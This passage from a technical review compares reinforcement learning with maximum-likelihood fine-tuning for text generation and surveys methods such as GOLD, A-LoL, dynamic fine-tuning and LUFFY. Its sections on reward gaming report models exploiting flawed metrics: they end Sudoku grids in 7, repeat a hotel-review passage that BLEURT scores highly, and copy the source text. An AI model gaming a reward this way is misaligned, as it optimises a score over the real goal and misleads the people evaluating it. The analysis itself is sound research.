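| Most probable token each time | 14.13 | 16.06 | 17.40 | 18.51 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 14.07 | 15.74 | 17.63 | 18.25 |
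| Sampling from the 20 most probable tokens | 10.08 | 15.38 | 11.23 | 16.57 |

GOLD evidently made the models much peakier, which explains why sampling hurt them so little. But sharpening a model's probabilities doesn't change which token is most probable, so it cannot explain GOLD-s's lead of 1.9 and 1.1 points in the first row. GOLD must also have changed which tokens were most probable.

Pang and He also say that GOLD reduces exposure bias because it trains on prefixes from the model's own distribution. But their approximation keeps only the current token's ratio, so GOLD still trains on human-written prefixes. Their evidence that GOLD reduces exposure bias is stronger than this explanation. In ratings of 736 generated questions, quality fell for maximum likelihood once questions were longer than 14 words, but stayed roughly level for GOLD-s. GOLD-s might do better on long questions because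 a more precise model makes fewer early mistakes and so has fewer bad prefixes to continue.

GOLD's lower recall did not make the language noticeably more uniform across inputs. On XSum, BART's summaries contained 18,835 different word pairs after GOLD training and 19,053 after maximum likelihood training, compared with 23,661 in the references. Lower recall would matter more in creative writing, where people want several different continuations, or in open-ended conversation, where the model might settle on one common reply.

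### Weights for whole outputs

Unlike GOLD, *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the human writer's probabilities with a model. Its method, A-LoL, first fine-tunes a model on the data by maximum likelihood, then freezes a copy and uses the copy's probabilities in place of the writer's. A-LoL treats the whole output as a single action, so each output has one weight, the ratio of the current model's probability to the frozen copy's. This ratio starts at 1, and A-LoL keeps it within a fixed range around 1 because training was unstable without a limit.

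GOLD gives unlikely tokens small weights, whereas A-LoL's ratio depends on how much the text's probability has changed since training began. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0015, GOLD without a minimum weight gives it a weight of 0.0015, but its factor in A-LoL's ratio is 1.5.

A-LoL can also use any score for a whole output, such as a classifier's rating of how safe a reply is. A small network predicts the average score the frozen model would get on each input. The method discards examples that score below this prediction and gives the rest more weight the further they exceed it. If every output had the same score and every weight were 1, the underlying formula would reduce to maximum likelihood.

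Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on existing conversations rather than on the reference texts used to compute BLEU. On the Helpful and Harmless data, with models of 7 billion parameters, people judged the A-LoL models the most helpful and safe. A-LoL's average reward was similar to that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, but its training was more stable. The comparison included a version of GOLD adapted to use the same reward.

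With BLEU as the reward, A-LoL would behave quite differently. Every reference scores perfectly against itself, so A-LoL would discard none of them. The references that most exceeded the predicted score would be those for inputs where the model's own outputs scored worst, so A-LoL would concentrate on hard inputs, while GOLD concentrates on easy tokens.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at similar weights from a different direction. For any positive number $u$, $u\ge1+\log u$. Applying this to the importance weight shows that, for rewards that are never negative,

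$$J(\theta)\ge\mathbb E_{y\sim b}\big[r(x,y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

If acceptable outputs get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the right-hand side is the maximum likelihood objective on the acceptable outputs. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on expected reward. But the bound becomes looser as the model's distribution moves away from the writer's, so later training may raise the bound without raising the reward much.

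Their example is a choice between two levers, one that always pays and one that pays half the time. Someone who chooses at random and keeps only the successes will record the better lever twice as often as the other. A model trained with maximum likelihood copies that proportion and earns 5/6 on average. With importance weights, examples of the better lever count more as the model comes to favour it, until the model chooses it every time. This works because the lever that succeeds more often also appears more often in the filtered data. When each input has only one reference and no failures are recorded, the data don't contain that information, so the weights can only strengthen preferences that the model already has or happens to develop.

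Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning solutions written by a Gemini model. They had no access to that model's probabilities, so they used the starting model's instead. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 60.6%, and on the easier MATH-500 benchmark the two were almost equal.

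Weighting each token separately did slightly worse than weighting whole solutions, scoring 63.3% on AIME and 60.6% on the science questions. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its method beats importance-weighted fine-tuning, but the formula it gives for importance-weighted fine-tuning is the weaker token-by-token version.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

Having blamed the factor $1/p$ for the poor generalisation of supervised fine-tuning, Wu, Zhou and colleagues remove it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. They call this dynamic fine-tuning. The program treats the probability as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, which for one token is then

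$$-\,p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)=-\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

This is GOLD's update with a return of 1, so dynamic fine-tuning is GOLD-δ without the minimum weight, the slowly changing copy of the model, or the initial phase of maximum likelihood training on the task. Wu, Zhou and colleagues cite GOLD and present their work as a more formal account of how supervised fine-tuning relates to RL, but GOLD had already used the same token weight.

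The gains were much larger than GOLD's. After training on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.9% before training. Weighting by the probability of the whole solution left the model at 15.8%, because multiplying the token probabilities gives weights so small that the model learned almost nothing.

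Part of the advantage may come from sampling the test answers at the normal temperature. GOLD's results show that sampling lowers the scores of a model trained by maximum likelihood much more than those of a model with a more peaked distribution. Repeating the test with the most probable token chosen at each step would show how much of the advantage remains.

The training data also mattered. With solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, ordinary fine-tuning reached 29.2% and dynamic fine-tuning 38.2%. Better solutions therefore gave maximum likelihood most of the gain that the new weighting had produced on the original data, although the weighting still added 9 points when combined with the better solutions.

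### When unlikely tokens are worth learning

A model may assign a token low probability because the token is noise, because it is one of many equally good choices, or because the model has not yet learned something. The probability does not distinguish between these cases. Giving the token a low weight is harmless in the first two cases, but in the third it keeps the model from learning what the demonstration could teach it.

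Under dynamic fine-tuning, the step for a reference token's raw score is $p(1-p)$, the same as the RL gradient in the earlier two-output example. The method removes sampling noise and exploration but keeps the vanishing gradient, which now applies to each token.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that this does harm on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. If a model doesn't know a date or a name, it gives the correct answer a low probability. On mathematics, by contrast, the tokens that ended with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which rarely affect whether a solution is right. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that dynamic fine-tuning improved some kinds of reasoning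 but was unstable on other tasks.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu et al., 2025) studied a family of losses on 27 benchmarks in seven domains. The loss for each reference token is $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the maximum likelihood loss, and at $\alpha=1$ it has the same gradient as dynamic fine-tuning. The gradient step on the token's logit is proportional to $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ when $\alpha=1$ and at about $p=0.91$ when $\alpha=10$.

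To predict which loss would suit a task, they measured the average probability that the model gave to the training references beforehand. It was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Mathematics makes up a large share of pre-training text, whereas such puzzles are probably absent from it. On mathematics, lower weights for unlikely tokens won clearly:

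| Model | Before training | Maximum likelihood | Maximum likelihood, ignoring tokens below 0.2 | Loss with $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Ignoring tokens with probability below 0.2 and leaving all other weights unchanged worked about as well as the smooth weighting. The unlikely tokens therefore caused the damage on these data, not how maximum likelihood weighted the rest. On medical reasoning the two losses performed about equally well, and on the puzzles maximum likelihood did better.

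These results suggest why GOLD was safer than its successor. GOLD's models had already learned the task by maximum likelihood, so the tokens they still found unlikely were more often noise, or words that others could have replaced, than things they had yet to learn. GOLD also gave every token a weight of at least 0.1, so none lost all influence. If such weights were applied directly to a general model in an unfamiliar domain, they would probably weaken the kind of learning that helped Kiegeland and Kreutzer's news model adapt to subtitles.

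### Mixing demonstrations with samples

Training can also combine demonstrations with the model's own samples. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LUFFY. For each mathematics problem, LUFFY adds one worked solution to seven of the model's own, then applies a version of GRPO to all eight. The demonstrations come from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, rather than from people, but the method would treat human-written ones the same way.

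Each solution's weight is its reward minus the group average. If all seven samples are wrong, the demonstration gets +0.875 and each sample gets −0.125. If three of the seven are right, the demonstration gets +0.5, and if all seven are right, every weight is zero. The model therefore imitates the demonstration most on problems where all its samples fail, and not at all on problems where they all succeed. Ordinary GRPO cannot learn from a problem with no correct samples, but adding the demonstration provides a gradient.

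Demonstrations also need an importance weight. Yan and colleagues set the probability under the model that wrote the demonstrations to 1 for every token, partly because that model and the one being trained divide text into tokens differently. The weight is then the trained model's probability of the token, as in GOLD. The model improved quickly at first, but training mostly reinforced demonstration tokens that already had high probability. Entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary RL, and the early lead disappeared.

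To fix this, they replaced the weight $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$. For a demonstration with a fixed positive advantage, the step in a token's raw score is then proportional to $0.1\,p(1-p)/(p+0.1)^2$, which is largest at a probability of about 0.08 instead of 0.5. The table compares how much each method emphasizes a single reference token, assuming a constant return of 1.

| Token's probability | Maximum likelihood | Dynamic fine-tuning | GOLD with a minimum weight of 0.1 | LUFFY |
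|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Only the relative sizes within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. LUFFY concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns a low but not near-zero probability. Both LUFFY and GOLD thus moved partway back towards maximum likelihood so that unlikely tokens still contribute to training.

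Yan and colleagues compared the alternatives on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three science and general knowledge benchmarks, which were not part of the training.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| RL on the model's own samples | 45.5 | 57.3 |
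| RL with a supervised loss added | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Demonstrations improved RL on mathematics whether the model trained on them before RL or during it. But LUFFY did better on other subjects than fine-tuning followed by RL, and took about 60% of the computing time. Simply adding a supervised loss to RL gave the worst result of all the trained models, although Wu, Tian and colleagues had found a similar mixture helpful in translation. Yan and colleagues found that the supervised loss made the model imitate the length of DeepSeek-R1's solutions too rigidly. *SRFT* (2025) keeps a supervised loss but controls its weight, and applies both supervised training and RL to demonstrations and the model's own samples in a single stage.

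The clearest evidence that demonstrations help comes from a weaker model. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems with ordinary RL, its own samples almost never succeeded and the reward fell to zero. When they added one demonstration per problem, the reward rose steadily. On an easier set of problems, ordinary RL worked without demonstrations.

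## When a higher metric score does not mean better text

Sparse rewards, noisy gradients and poor exploration keep RL from raising the score it trains on. For example, the average reward on NarrativeQA stayed at about 0.10. RL can also raise the score without improving the text, which researchers call reward gaming. A stronger optimiser would help RL raise the score but make reward gaming worse. In a study that evaluates models by the reward itself, failing to raise the score counts against RL, but reward gaming counts in its favour.

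Even a decent metric exaggerates progress. Suppose that a score is the sum of an output's true quality and an unrelated error, and that the two have equal variance across the model's outputs. An output that scores 10 points above average is then only 5 points better on average, and the other 5 points are error. Training on such scores would still improve the text, but quality would rise half as fast as the score. Quality falls only if training leads the model to outputs that score well because of their faults or despite serious ones.

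### What n-gram overlap misses

With the reference "the committee approved the new budget on Friday", the usual metrics rank three possible outputs as follows:

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved the new budget on Friday the committee | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| the committee rejected the new budget on Friday | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| on Friday the panel passed the new budget | 0 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

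The only acceptable sentence scores lowest in every column, below a scrambled sentence and one that states the opposite. Its BLEU is zero because none of its four-word runs occurs in the reference. Programs that score single sentences often replace such zeros with small positive numbers. GLEU, a variant that Google designed for RL, counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference and divides by the total number of such runs in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. This avoids the zero but leaves the ranking unchanged.

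Adding a second reference with the paraphrase's wording would raise the paraphrase's BLEU to 1, because BLEU counts a match with any reference. But most training sets have only one reference per input.

When researchers use BLEU only for evaluation, it hardly matters that it can give scrambled sentences high scores, because a model trained by maximum likelihood rarely writes them. Under RL, any scrambled sentence that the model samples becomes more probable if it scores above the baseline.

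### Human ratings of two early systems

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the network whose BLEU score rose with RL on English to French but not on English to German. Google's researchers first trained it with maximum likelihood on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, then continued with RL on GLEU plus a small share of the maximum likelihood loss. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system in the table combines eight models.

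| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Maximum likelihood | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Maximum likelihood, then RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

RL raised BLEU by 0.81 points, but the raters saw no improvement. The researchers offered three possible reasons: too few sentences, too small a gain for people to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality. In the other rows, ratings rose by 0.18 points per BLEU point between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, which suggests that a 0.81-point BLEU gain would raise ratings by about 0.14. A sample of 500 sentences could be too small to detect that difference. The result therefore doesn't prove that RL exploited flaws in the metric, but it led Google to leave RL out of its experiments on production data.

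About half of RL's BLEU gain came from correcting faults that a better search could also correct. With plain beam search, maximum likelihood scored 30.3 BLEU on the development data and RL scored 32.0. After the researchers adjusted the search to stop favouring short translations and to cover the whole source sentence, maximum likelihood reached 31.4 and RL 32.2, which reduced RL's advantage from 1.7 points to 0.8.

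Summarisation is a much clearer case. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained recurrent networks on the CNN/Daily Mail news articles, first with maximum likelihood and then with self-critical training on ROUGE-L. They ran the second phase with the RL loss alone and with a mixture of the two losses. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

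| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then RL alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then RL and maximum likelihood mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL alone produced the summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but they were by far the least readable. One summary, about a Formula 1 race, trailed off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the maximum likelihood summary. Such fragments contain words that match the reference summary, and ROUGE does not measure whether those words form sentences. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

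The mixed loss achieved only about 40% of pure RL's gain in ROUGE-L but received the best ratings. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that the maximum likelihood loss makes the network a language model of human summaries, which should keep its sentences readable. The mixed loss was rated only 0.3 points higher than maximum likelihood alone, a small difference for 100 articles, but the 2.6-point drop under pure RL is large. These networks had no general pre-training apart from word vectors, so RL might do less damage to a current model's writing.

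### Holding the model near its starting point

A KL penalty is another way to limit gaming. On the film-review task, Ramamurthy and colleagues also trained models without one. They measured how natural the language was by its perplexity, where lower is better.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
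| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

The optimiser could evidently raise the score easily. PPO's gain in the main comparison was modest because keeping the text natural limited it, not because RL had failed to learn.

Ramamurthy and colleagues regard the runs without the penalty as reward gaming, probably rightly. But high perplexity is imperfect evidence of gaming, because a relentlessly positive review is less probable than an average one even if it is well written. Perplexity also reached 41.0 in a run that kept the penalty but gave early tokens as much credit for the final score as late ones, and that run's sentiment score was only 0.651.

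On CommonGen and ToTTo, where the starting model was poor, the penalty instead encouraged copying of the input. The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty suggests why. Suppose the starting model copies the given words with probability 0.1, and a copy scores 0.3 because the reference contains the same words. Suppose it also writes a good sentence, which would score 0.8, once in a million attempts. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the probability of copying by $e^{3}\approx20$ and that of the good sentence by $e^{8}\approx2{,}981$. Copying is still nearly 700 times as likely, so even a perfectly trained model would copy. The good sentence would become more likely than copying only if the coefficient fell below about 0.043, which would also weaken the protection against gaming the metric.

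If a warm start raises the probability of the good sentence to 0.01 and lowers the probability of copying to 0.001, then with the same penalty the good sentence becomes about 1,500 times as likely as copying. Ramamurthy and colleagues likewise found that basing the penalty on the fine-tuned model reduced copying.

### Learned metrics

Networks trained on human judgements usually agree with people better than BLEU does, at least on text like their training data, but RL changes the text they score. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar et al., 2022) showed how much damage a rare error can then do.

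The test case was Sudoku, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. A small network received the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward came from a classifier trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only training grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7.

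Under RL, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the outputs ended in 7, but fewer than 15% of all outputs were valid. Maximum likelihood training on the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, gave valid outputs 74.7% of the time.

Both methods learned from the same errors. Maximum likelihood reproduces an error about as often as it occurs in the data, here once in a thousand grids, whereas RL makes it more common as long as it raises the reward. The 99.3% accuracy is an average over a fixed set of grids, so it doesn't measure what happens when the model starts producing mostly the exceptions. The experiment does exaggerate the danger in one respect, because Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming the reward.

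They found similar problems with real text:

- In Chinese-to-English translation, they trained a network to predict which words experts had marked as errors. Experts had accepted 98.3% of ellipses ("..."), and after RL more than three quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for maximum likelihood. In another run, the favoured token was "conduct", which produced phrases such as "conduct the evidence".
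- In summarisation, the reward was a classifier of whether the articles supported the summary. Its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After RL, over 90% of the summaries had at most two.
- With BLEURT, a learned translation metric, as the reward, translations of long German passages became more and more repetitive while the score rose. BLEURT's training data contained almost no repetitive text, and it scored very repetitive translations no lower than normal ones.

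*RIVAL* (2025) reports the same pattern in subtitle translation with GRPO. Rewards from a reward model with 99.5% accuracy rose steadily, but the translations were worse than those of a model fine-tuned on the same source texts, and some added content that was not in the source. The reward model had learned to recognise the initial model's weak translations, and RL soon made the outputs unlike those translations.

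#### Translations that fit any source

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared metrics by training on each one. They trained Transformers by maximum likelihood, then applied minimum risk training with each metric and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on it. The table gives the relative changes for English to German. BERTScore compares the meanings of words with those in the reference, and BARTScore uses the probability that another language model gives to the text.

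| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |

Training on BLEU did not raise BLEU, presumably because it started from the checkpoint with the best BLEU. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT but ruined the translations. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, whatever their subject, the model wrote one of two nearly identical German passages praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT gives this passage 0.87 even when the reference is "123". In German-to-English translation, training on BARTScore led to outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

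The translation training data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Yan, Wang and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data, drawn from similar sources, led it to score these sentences too highly. They blame BARTScore's design, because a metric based on probability gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate, including simple repetition.

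The result for COMET is harder to interpret. BLEU fell by 15%, but UniTE, another learned metric, rose by about 10%. The model may have started producing good translations worded differently from the references, or text that exploits a weakness the two metrics share because both build on the same pre-trained network. The study had no human raters, so we can't tell which happened.

Giving the maximum likelihood loss a weight of 40% to 60% worked against BLEURT's flaw, and so did averaging BLEURT with a second metric. With BERTScore or COMET added, the repeated passages disappeared because the hotel review scores badly on both.

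### Where metric rewards have worked

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward for following general instructions, even though acceptable answers to an instruction may overlap little with any one reference. They first tested the metric on 889 prompts for which users had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. With five references, all written by other language models, BLEU matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two strong reward models and 65% for picking the longer answer. This depended on good references, and agreement was only 61% with a single reference from a model of 0.5 billion parameters.

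They then applied GRPO to 5,000 prompts where the starting model had low BLEU, and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts and references. Scores are averages over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Starting model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | RL, random reward | RL, BLEU | RL, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
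| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after a warm start | 29.1 | 33.2 | – | 32.2 | 31.6 |

RL on BLEU beat maximum likelihood with both Qwen models and fell slightly behind it with Llama. The random reward, a control like the constant reward in Choshen and colleagues' translation experiment, produced little or no gain, so the model must have learned something from BLEU. Supervised fine-tuning made only one pass through the data, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a fully fair comparison is difficult.

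Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter model without knowing which reward had produced each answer. They judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good as the one trained with the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures include ties, so they support rough equality at best, and the paper reports no human comparison with supervised fine-tuning. In an automatic check of individual claims, the BLEU-trained answers were more factual than both alternatives on two of three question sets.

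Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better algorithms, but their experiments don't separate these causes. The starting model probably matters a great deal. If nearly all of a model's samples are fluent, differences in their BLEU scores depend less on broken grammar and more on whether the samples contain the right facts, headings and terms. In one of the paper's examples, matching the figure of 6.1 billion for the world's population raised the better answer's score. Long answers also contain hundreds of n-grams, so a chance match on a single word affects the score less than it would in a translated sentence. Training was also brief, at about 1,250 batches of 32 outputs, compared with 400,000 steps in Google's 2016 system. With longer training, the model might have learned more ways to exploit the metric. BLEU agreed poorly with preferences on mathematics,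 where correct solutions can look very different from one another.

#### Patching learned metrics in translation

Recent translation work relies on learned metrics and has repeatedly run into their flaws. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) trained models to translate without reference translations, using MetricX, a network that rates a translation from the source alone. Such metrics can give a high score to a fluent translation into the wrong language and a perfect score to an unchanged copy of the source. RL with MetricX alone led some models to repeat the input.

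Liu and colleagues added two checks. An output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score, and a word-matching score lowers the reward if the output leaves out source words or adds unrelated ones. RL with these checks raised LLaMAX3-8B's average BLEU over 1,414 language directions from 17.3 to 19.5, and its rating by a Gemini model that saw the references from 57 to 67. Neither BLEU nor the Gemini rating was part of the reward. Fine-tuning the same model by maximum likelihood on the best of 32 translations of each sentence, chosen with the same reward, reached a BLEU of 18.8, so RL gained more BLEU from that reward.

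Whether a model games a reward depends on the starting model as well as the reward. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), GRPO with two combined rewards improved a Qwen model's translations, but a Llama model trained the same way mostly stopped writing Chinese when translating into Chinese. Rebalancing the two rewards cut the share of non-Chinese outputs from about 70% to 6%. In *GRRM* (2026), by contrast, one reward model failed both for a model that reasons before translating and for one that doesn't, which points to the reward as the cause.

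Crude metrics can be harder to exploit. *TAPO* (2026), which uses translation quality as an extra reward in multilingual mathematics training, reports that models soon learned to copy the source text when the metric was xCOMET. The character-matching metric chrF++ was less prone to this problem, since a copied Swahili sentence shares few characters with an English reference. N-gram metrics undervalue many good outputs, but few kinds of bad output score very well, because it is hard to match a reference's wording closely without writing something similar. A competent model seldom produces the exceptions.

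*TranslateGemma Technical Report* compares the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma model with the Gemma 3 model it started from, using weighted counts of errors marked by professional translators. The trained model was clearly better in seven of ten language pairs, about equal in the two pairs into German, and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. On a different test set, scores from MetricX, a version of which was part of the RL reward, improved in all 55 pairs. From English to German, the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19, while the error score from translators rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The comparison covers the whole training process, including supervised fine-tuning on translations selected with MetricX, so RL is not solely responsible for either the gains or the mismatch.

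A reward trained on new human judgements can also do better than a standard metric. For CommonGen, Ramamurthy and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of sentences from their trained models, and trained a reward model on the answers for 417 pairs. They then ran RL from the fine-tuned model, once with this reward and once with METEOR. People preferred the output from the new reward 682 times and the output from METEOR 587 times, a modest lead that came from changing the reward rather than the optimiser.

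### Likelihood is a proxy too

Maximum likelihood doesn't measure quality either. If the reference word is "approved" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the other half goes to "passed" or to "rejected". *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* argues for RL on the grounds that training on references alone doesn't teach the model which wrong outputs are better than others. BLEU would also give "passed" and "rejected" the same score, but it generally ranks a sentence with one wrong word above one with several.

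The likelihood loss is harder to game during training because it is computed on fixed, human-written text, so a model can lower it only by giving that text more probability. This safeguard does not apply when a system searches for its own most probable output. As Pang and colleagues note, very short translations and repetitive text often have high probability under models trained this way. Google's adjustments to beam search corrected for this kind of error and raised the maximum likelihood model's BLEU by 1.1 points.

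## Conditions under which reinforcement learning beats maximum likelihood

Likelihood and n-gram overlap are both imperfect measures of quality, so which objective works better depends on the starting model, the reward and the references. The evidence so far suggests that RL beats maximum likelihood under three conditions, each of which leads to a testable prediction:

- **The starting model sometimes succeeds.** If it almost never does, RL should fail even where maximum likelihood works.
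- **The reward tracks the goal.** RL's lead should be largest where the reward checks the same thing as the evaluation.
- **Good references are missing, or worse than the model's best samples.** Adding good references should shrink RL's lead.

### Testing the conditions

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) examines how much initial success RL needs by applying it to one model at different stages of pre-training. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy on school mathematics problems with GRPO, with SFT on one worked solution per problem, or with SFT followed by GRPO.

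After training on 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, and RL raised this to about 18%. However, some RL runs that started from checkpoints trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens never improved. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone beat SFT on single attempts and matched SFT followed by RL. Checkpoints that solved more problems before RL generally also solved more after it.

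RL did less well relative to SFT on the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark. A model with 4 billion parameters started with a higher success rate than the smaller model but gained no more from RL, so a higher initial success rate doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training helped much more than increasing model size, and RL then matched SFT.

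Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the reward in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* by training Llama-3.1-8B with SFT and with GRPO on five tasks whose output a program can check.

| Task | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 64.6 |
| Programming | 60.5 | 65.6 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 85.2 |
| Ranking documents | 52.8 | 55.7 |

These scores average 65.1 for SFT and 72.2 for RL. (The paper reports 61.5 for SFT, which does not match its five scores.) Almost three quarters of the difference comes from instruction following, where a program can check whether a reply meets explicit requirements, such as a word limit. The evaluation relies largely on similar checks. On the other four tasks, RL led by only 2.4 points on average. It scored slightly lower than SFT on logic puzzles, where a program generated the training data from templates, so accurate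 references were probably easy to obtain.

Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of references, using a data set with an average of 23 correct solutions per problem. When SFT used all of them instead of one, it beat RL at 8 and 32 attempts per problem, and SFT followed by RL did best on single attempts. RL's advantage therefore shrank with more references, although few developers have 23 good solutions for every problem.

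### Learning from human preferences

No program can reliably check whether a summary or a conversational reply is good, so developers turned to human judgements. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) collected people's choices between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used the model's scores as the reward for RL. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the same approach to general instructions, after SFT on demonstrations.

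This approach can make a model's outputs better than its references. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4 usually chose the RL models' summaries over those in the data set. Training a model only to copy the data set's summaries does not directly reward it for improving on them.

The need for RL is less obvious once people have made their choices. A developer could train the language model directly on those preferences, as DPO does, without a separate reward model or any sampling. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RL and direct training produce the same model under certain assumptions. "Likelihood" in their title mostly refers to the likelihood of people's choices, not of reference texts.

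#### When the two routes agree

Suppose people preferred output $y^+$ to output $y^-$ for the same input. The usual model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is

$$P(y^+\text{ preferred to }y^-)=\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The RL method first fits a reward function $r$ to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices, then trains the language model to maximize expected reward plus entropy. The direct method replaces $r(y)$ with the language model's log-probability, $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the same likelihood.

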